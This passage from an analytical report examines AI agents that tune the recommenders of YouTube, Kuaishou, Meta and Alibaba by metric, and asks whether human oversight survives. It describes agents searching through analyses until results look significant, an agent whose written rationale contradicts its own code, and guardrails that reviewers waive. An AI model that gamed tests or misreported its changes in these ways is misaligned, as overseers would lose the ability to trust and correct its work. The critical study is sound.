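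Engineers can also impose crude limits. Sculley and colleagues recommend capping how often a system may take a given action, with an alarm when it reaches the cap, and checking that predicted totals match observed ones. Facebook already had a list of repeat offenders, so it could perhaps have kept all their posts out of the ranked feed until it found the bug. That would have hidden harmless posts as well, and people would have complained. In such a case, limited understanding gives control worse side effects, and the company loses control only if it cannot tolerate them.

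A company can also reduce accumulated debt by rebuilding the system. Sculley and colleagues say that scrapping a tangled data system and starting again is a major investment, but think it can greatly reduce later costs. X replaced hundreds of hand-built features with a learned model, and Google is considering a rebuild. The company has to check that the new system is as good as the old one, and if it cannot explain the old one, it has to compare their results. The rebuild can easily lose a forgotten rule that blocked a particular kind of scam if no metric measured the rule's effect.

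## AI agents that change recommenders by metric

A team that controls its recommender through repeated adjustments, as X's seems to, can work only as fast as its engineers think of changes, write them and read the results. In 2026 several companies handed much of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a code editor and a database. The agents propose changes to a recommender, write the code, test it and keep the changes that raise the chosen metrics. They are a good test of Christiano's premise that people will come to select repairs by metric.

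### YouTube's two loops

Wang and colleagues built a system at YouTube that automates the outer of the two nested problems described earlier. Training still solves the inner problem by fitting a ranking model to a proxy reward, a formula that turns a user's actions in a session into a number. For the outer problem, engineers used to choose the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training), the network's architecture and the reward by hand. Language models from Google's Gemini family now propose and test these choices.

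An offline agent runs every five minutes in one of three roles, working on optimisers, architectures or rewards. Its prompt contains the current settings and a history of earlier attempts, with the best offline results first. The language model proposes a change, typically about ten lines of code, and briefly explains why it might help. The system then trains a model with the change and scores the result. For a new optimiser or architecture, the score is the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors.

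Once a day, an online agent ranks the candidates, puts the top few into live A/B tests, ends the tests of any that have dropped out of the top group, and collects the north-star results. Both agents use a shared journal of every configuration tried, with its offline score and any live results, so the offline agent can avoid changes that look good in training but have failed with users.

In the prompt that Wang and colleagues publish, the guardrail is a written instruction to the online agent to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1 per cent. A language model may overlook an instruction, whereas NetEase enforces its guardrails with ordinary code. YouTube's engineers review the metrics at the end, so they could still catch a breach.

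The table gives the percentage gain from each change, with 95 per cent intervals. The first seven changes were to the page where people watch videos, and the last two were to a different part of the site. Wang and colleagues do not name the metrics.

| Change | Metric for all of YouTube | Metric for that part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
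| Training four times faster | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) |
| New architecture | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined architecture | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward formula | +0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17 (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |
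| New optimiser, elsewhere | +0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| New architecture, elsewhere | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10 (0.98 to 1.22) |

On average, the agents' improvements beat 64 per cent of engineers' manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73 per cent on the narrower one. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, whereas engineers ran between one and ten by hand, and the language models cost about $20,000 over six months. The agents may have beaten most manual launches because they tried more ideas, not because their ideas were better, since anyone who tries ten times as many ideas will tend to find larger improvements.

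### An agent that rewrites the reward

An agent that edits a recommender's reward changes what the model learns to predict, and therefore what counts as success for the recommender, whereas a new optimiser or architecture helps the model predict the same reward more accurately.

The agent queries the logs for behaviour that goes with heavy use, then writes a new reward formula based on what it finds. A reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one that also includes satisfaction, so a lower loss does not show that a formula is better. The agent instead measures how well the newly trained model's predictions match something else in the logs, such as whether people watched a video for a long time. If people regret some of those long watches, the reward and the test that selects it can both count them as successes.

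The old formula had the form (A + B) × C. The agent multiplied it by a new factor, N, based on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. Wang and colleagues leave out the details, but their outline shows that N falls from 1 as some logged quantity rises, down to a minimum. An invented version would be

N = max(0.2, 1 − idle minutes / 10)

A video that scored 10 points under the old formula would now score 9 if the viewer last touched the screen a minute ago, and 2 if it was eight minutes ago. The change would lower the scores of videos that may be playing to an empty room, which seems sensible, but also of a concert that somebody enjoys while cooking. It would also favour videos that keep people tapping. One could not tell from a 0.17 per cent gain in an average whether people who listen while cooking were worse off.

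The agents also retuned the existing reward, this time using only the results of live tests. Engineers had tried for months to find settings that improved both the YouTube-wide metric and the narrower one. The online agent found such settings in two weeks by adjusting four numbers. Wang and colleagues don't explain why those four values work.

Wang and colleagues say that engineers now only have to give the offline agent the initial research idea and review the final metrics. Engineers could also read the code, but a reviewer who looks only at metrics will have little reason to question a reward that raised all of them.

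### Kuaishou's AgentX

People have more opportunities to intervene in Kuaishou's AgentX system. One agent turns a request, such as raising watch time, into specific proposals. Engineers review the shortlisted proposals before another agent writes any code. A third agent runs the A/B test and recommends whether to keep the change, discard it or extend the test.

*AgentX* reports that three copies of the system worked for three weeks and produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached an A/B test and 10 were good enough to launch. Eight of the ten were for the main feed, where they raised time spent in the app by a total of 0.561 per cent. The other two, in the local-services section, were worth more than 100 million yuan in annual revenue.

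Each copy ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, but its ideas were only about half as likely to succeed (2.7 against 5.1 per cent). Each week, a copy produced almost 14 times as many launchable changes as an engineer but only 3.7 times the gain in app time, so its typical change added perhaps a third as much app time or less. Agents like these push a company towards many small launches, which can let unmeasured losses build up unnoticed.

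The review stage mainly checked whether an idea could be run. Of the 268 rejected ideas, 65 per cent needed a setting that another experiment was already using, and 14.5 per cent needed data that Kuaishou's systems did not supply. Only 1.2 per cent, about three ideas, were rejected because the hypothesis was weak or the change seemed too risky or unlikely to have an effect. The number of weak ideas may be higher, because Kuaishou recorded only one fault per idea and gave priority to clashes over settings.

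The guardrails also allow trade-offs. Kuaishou combines several business objectives into one score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. The paper describes its thresholds as "attention signals, not absolute blocks", although severe deterioration still stops a change automatically. In moderate cases, reviewers can make an exception if the benefit is large enough. This avoids rejecting good changes because of noise in a minor metric, but the veto then depends on what reviewers consider a large enough benefit.

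### Shorter cycles and less supervision

*CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that adjusts a live video recommender every three days. The videos come from several sources, and the agent decides how many candidates each source may supply. It gives a reason for every change, and ordinary code keeps the total within a fixed limit. In the second of three tested rounds, the agent overcorrected, and its changes had no measurable effect. The version Meta deployed raised viewing sessions by 0.16 per cent and watch time by 0.15 per cent.

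Three days is too short to detect most slow effects. If a ranking change takes a month to have half of its effect on daily users, as the workshop of platform experts estimated, a three-day test captures

1 − 2^(−3/30) ≈ 7%

of it. The agent's memory covers only the last three cycles, so it forgets each result before most of any slow effect has appeared. A person supervises the loop for now, but Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to take over this supervision gradually as confidence in the agent grows.

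*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, describes agents intended for "human-free operation". They read research papers, edit the model and write general rules based on past trials. In a seven-day A/B test on a shopping platform in Southeast Asia, the resulting model raised advertising revenue by 1.85 per cent and the click-through rate by 1.02 per cent. The paper reports no other live results. Bing's faulty search page also raised revenue and clicks on advertisements, so these gains are weak evidence that shoppers got better recommendations.

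*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with human experts on Kuaishou's shopping recommendations. The agent tested five strategies in eight days, and the last raised the value of goods sold by 4.8 per cent (2.4 to 7.3). The experts took 14 days to reach a rise of 2.7 per cent (−0.2 to 5.6). If the two tests were independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to 5.9 percentage points, so the agent's lead could be due to chance, especially as its result was the highest of five. Human experts could stop any of the agent's strategies that endangered the system, but did not change the strategies or judge their benefits.

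In a newer deployment at Meta, agents work on the search suggestions that people see before they type anything. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports that the agents tried 1,097 changes in 31 days and kept 325. The resulting model raised the number of searches by 0.23 ± 0.15 per cent. It also slowed the suggestions, which worsened a guardrail metric, but the team accepted this in exchange for the extra engagement. Human review may therefore not protect a guardrail if the reviewers also want the gain.

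### Useless changes that pass their tests

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, none of which has any real effect. An A/B test at the 95 per cent level will find a useless change significantly better 2.5 per cent of the time, and significantly worse just as often. The expected number of apparent improvements is

100 × 0.025 = 2.5

so two or three of the changes will look beneficial by chance. The probability that at least one will is 1 − 0.975^100, or 92 per cent. An engineer who tests five useless changes a week will see such a fluke about once every eight weeks, but a system that tests 100 a week will produce about 130 a year.

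AgentX launched 100 tests and found 10 winners. If most of the 100 changes did nothing, two or three of the winners could be flukes. Kuaishou also requires a minimum gain, which reduces the number of flukes, but it extends some unclear tests, which can increase it.

Regressional Goodhart also inflates the recorded gains of changes that do work. If a change truly adds 0.03 per cent and the standard error is 0.03, it passes only when the test measures a gain above 0.059 per cent, so its recorded gain is at least about twice the true one. If Kuaishou's total of 0.561 per cent is a sum of such measurements, it is probably too high.

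The narrower YouTube gains are much harder to explain as luck. The gain from the new reward formula is more than seven standard errors above zero, which chance would not produce even in many thousands of tests. The evidence for the YouTube-wide gain from the retuned reward is weaker, because that gain is about 2.8 standard errors above zero. Roughly one useless change in 400 would produce a result that strong by chance, or about one a month if 100 useless changes were tested each week.

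Offline tests can be more lenient. Meta's agents kept a change to the search suggestions if it beat a control run by 0.0005, a margin that Li and colleagues took from the average difference between past control runs. If they averaged the sizes of the differences, ignoring sign, and the differences follow a bell curve, about 21 per cent of useless changes would pass. The agents kept 30 per cent of the changes they tried, so many of the 325 may do nothing except add to the technical debt, even though the live test showed that together they help.

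At NetEase, a lucky result becomes the standard for later comparisons. Meta had some protection against this because it ran fresh controls in every round. NetEase's system could adjust its threshold for noise, but Zhang and colleagues found this feature switched off in the version they audited. They recommend repeating a test before using its result to change the baseline.

An agent can also analyse the same test in many ways until something looks significant. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) describes eleven language models that analysed experiments with no real effect. They reported a significant effect in 9.6 to 12.5 per cent of experiments, instead of the expected 5, when they could try one analysis after another on the complete data. The rate fell to between 5.4 and 7.9 per cent when they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next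 batch of data.

This kind of search used to be limited because it took hours of an analyst's time, according to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026). The paper reports that finished sessions are now audited for signs of it. However, *RecSys Factory* (2026), which covers agents in three business lines, acknowledges that its reported gains are not corrected for the number of comparisons.

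The simplest safeguard is to test every winning change again on new users. A useless change has a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking better both times, and retesting adds little work because only the winners need a second test. But retesting confirms only that the effect on the metric is real, so a change that raises watch time by making it harder for people to stop will still pass.

### Whether people still work out the repairs

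YouTube's retuned reward fits the fourth premise closely. Engineers could not find good settings themselves, an agent found some by trial and error, and these were chosen based on two metrics. The pace of the experiments also makes them hard to study. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week examining 100 experiments would have 24 minutes for each.

Kuaishou also uses metrics to select its agents' instructions. A program rewrites an agent's instructions, runs the agent on the same tasks with the old and new versions, and keeps the new version if a language model scores the resulting work clearly higher. In one case, the score rose from 75 to 98 per cent in five rounds, on tasks that a language model had also written.

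People can, however, read what the agents do. YouTube's agent changes about ten lines at a time and explains each change. Meta saves each accepted change to the search suggestions separately, so engineers can rebuild the model one step at a time, which should make a harmful change easier to find. NetEase's archive is less useful because it is incomplete. It covers 1,586 completed evaluations but does not reliably show which offline candidates went into the packages that the company later tested on users.

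People also still repair the metrics. Meta's first agents aimed to predict clicks on search suggestions, and their offline gains did not reliably hold up in live use. Engineers found that the metric put too much weight on easy predictions, where people were heading straight for a particular destination. They replaced it with a measure that gives more weight to what people do after clicking. The engineers made the kind of diagnosis that Christiano expects to become impossible, but they chose the weights by checking which offline measures had moved with live engagement in earlier tests.

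When AgentX designs new ranking models, it must show both that a change works and why. Before training, an agent must name the mechanism it expects and a measurement that would confirm it. In one case, a model with a new gate, a component that scales the signals passing through a network, was slightly more accurate. Measurements showed that the gate had stayed almost shut throughout training, so the expected mechanism could hardly have caused the gain, and the system did not record it. A one-line correction opened the gate, and the gain became about seven times as large. A company that applied this rule everywhere would not be selecting changes by metric alone.

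A stated reason can still be wrong. In the same paper's main example, an agent promoted videos according to a score P, based on how often people shared, saved or replayed them. The live gains were too small to be reliable, and an evaluating agent blamed low-quality bait, which also attracts shares and replays. The next version therefore used a "quality gate", which replaces P with

max(P − τ, 0)

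where τ is a fixed threshold. Suppose τ is 0.4, a good video has a P of 0.5 and a piece of bait has 0.9. Before the repair, the bait gets 1.8 times the good video's boost. Afterwards the boosts are proportional to 0.5 and 0.1, so the bait gets five times as much. Unless P already excludes bait in some other way, this gate makes the stated problem worse. User watch time nevertheless rose by 0.071 per cent, compared with 0.021 per cent for the first version. The new version also changed two other parts of the formula, so the test cannot show which of the three changes helped.

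Here the code was readable and the metric improved, but the written reason did not match the code. Anyone who worked through the formula could have noticed the mismatch in a few minutes, although a reviewer who looked only at the results would have had no cause to check the formula.

The premise is therefore partly true of these systems. They now use metrics to select many repairs and at least one reward, faster than engineers are likely to study them. But people chose the metrics, and they can still read the changes and sometimes work out what is wrong. The companies seem to have given up some understanding for speed. They could reverse this by testing fewer changes, but that would become harder if competitors kept testing more or if the engineers who used to do the work moved on.

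### Missing measurements

None of the papers reports what users thought of the changed feeds some months later. YouTube's unnamed north-star metrics may include surveys, but Wang and colleagues do not report survey results separately. The papers also do not compare users who received all the agents' changes with a holdout group that received none for half a year, the comparison most likely to reveal small losses that add up. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's checklist that they do not discuss the risk of a badly specified reward in concrete terms.

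The papers also don't report how often people vetoed a change that had done well in its A/B test. That number would show whether the final review adds any judgement beyond the metrics. If a reviewer approved every successful test for a year, they may have had good reason each time, but an automatic rule would have made the same decisions.

Nobody tested whether engineers could predict the effects of the agents' changes. Jiang and colleagues came closest, but they tested a language model, which scored strategies for overall quality. When one strategy had raised the main metric and another had lowered it, the model gave the first a higher score 87 per cent of the time. They do not say how many strategies they compared. Engineers could take the same test. If they did much worse than the model, the company might still choose its launches well, but it would depend on software to predict the launches'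 effects.
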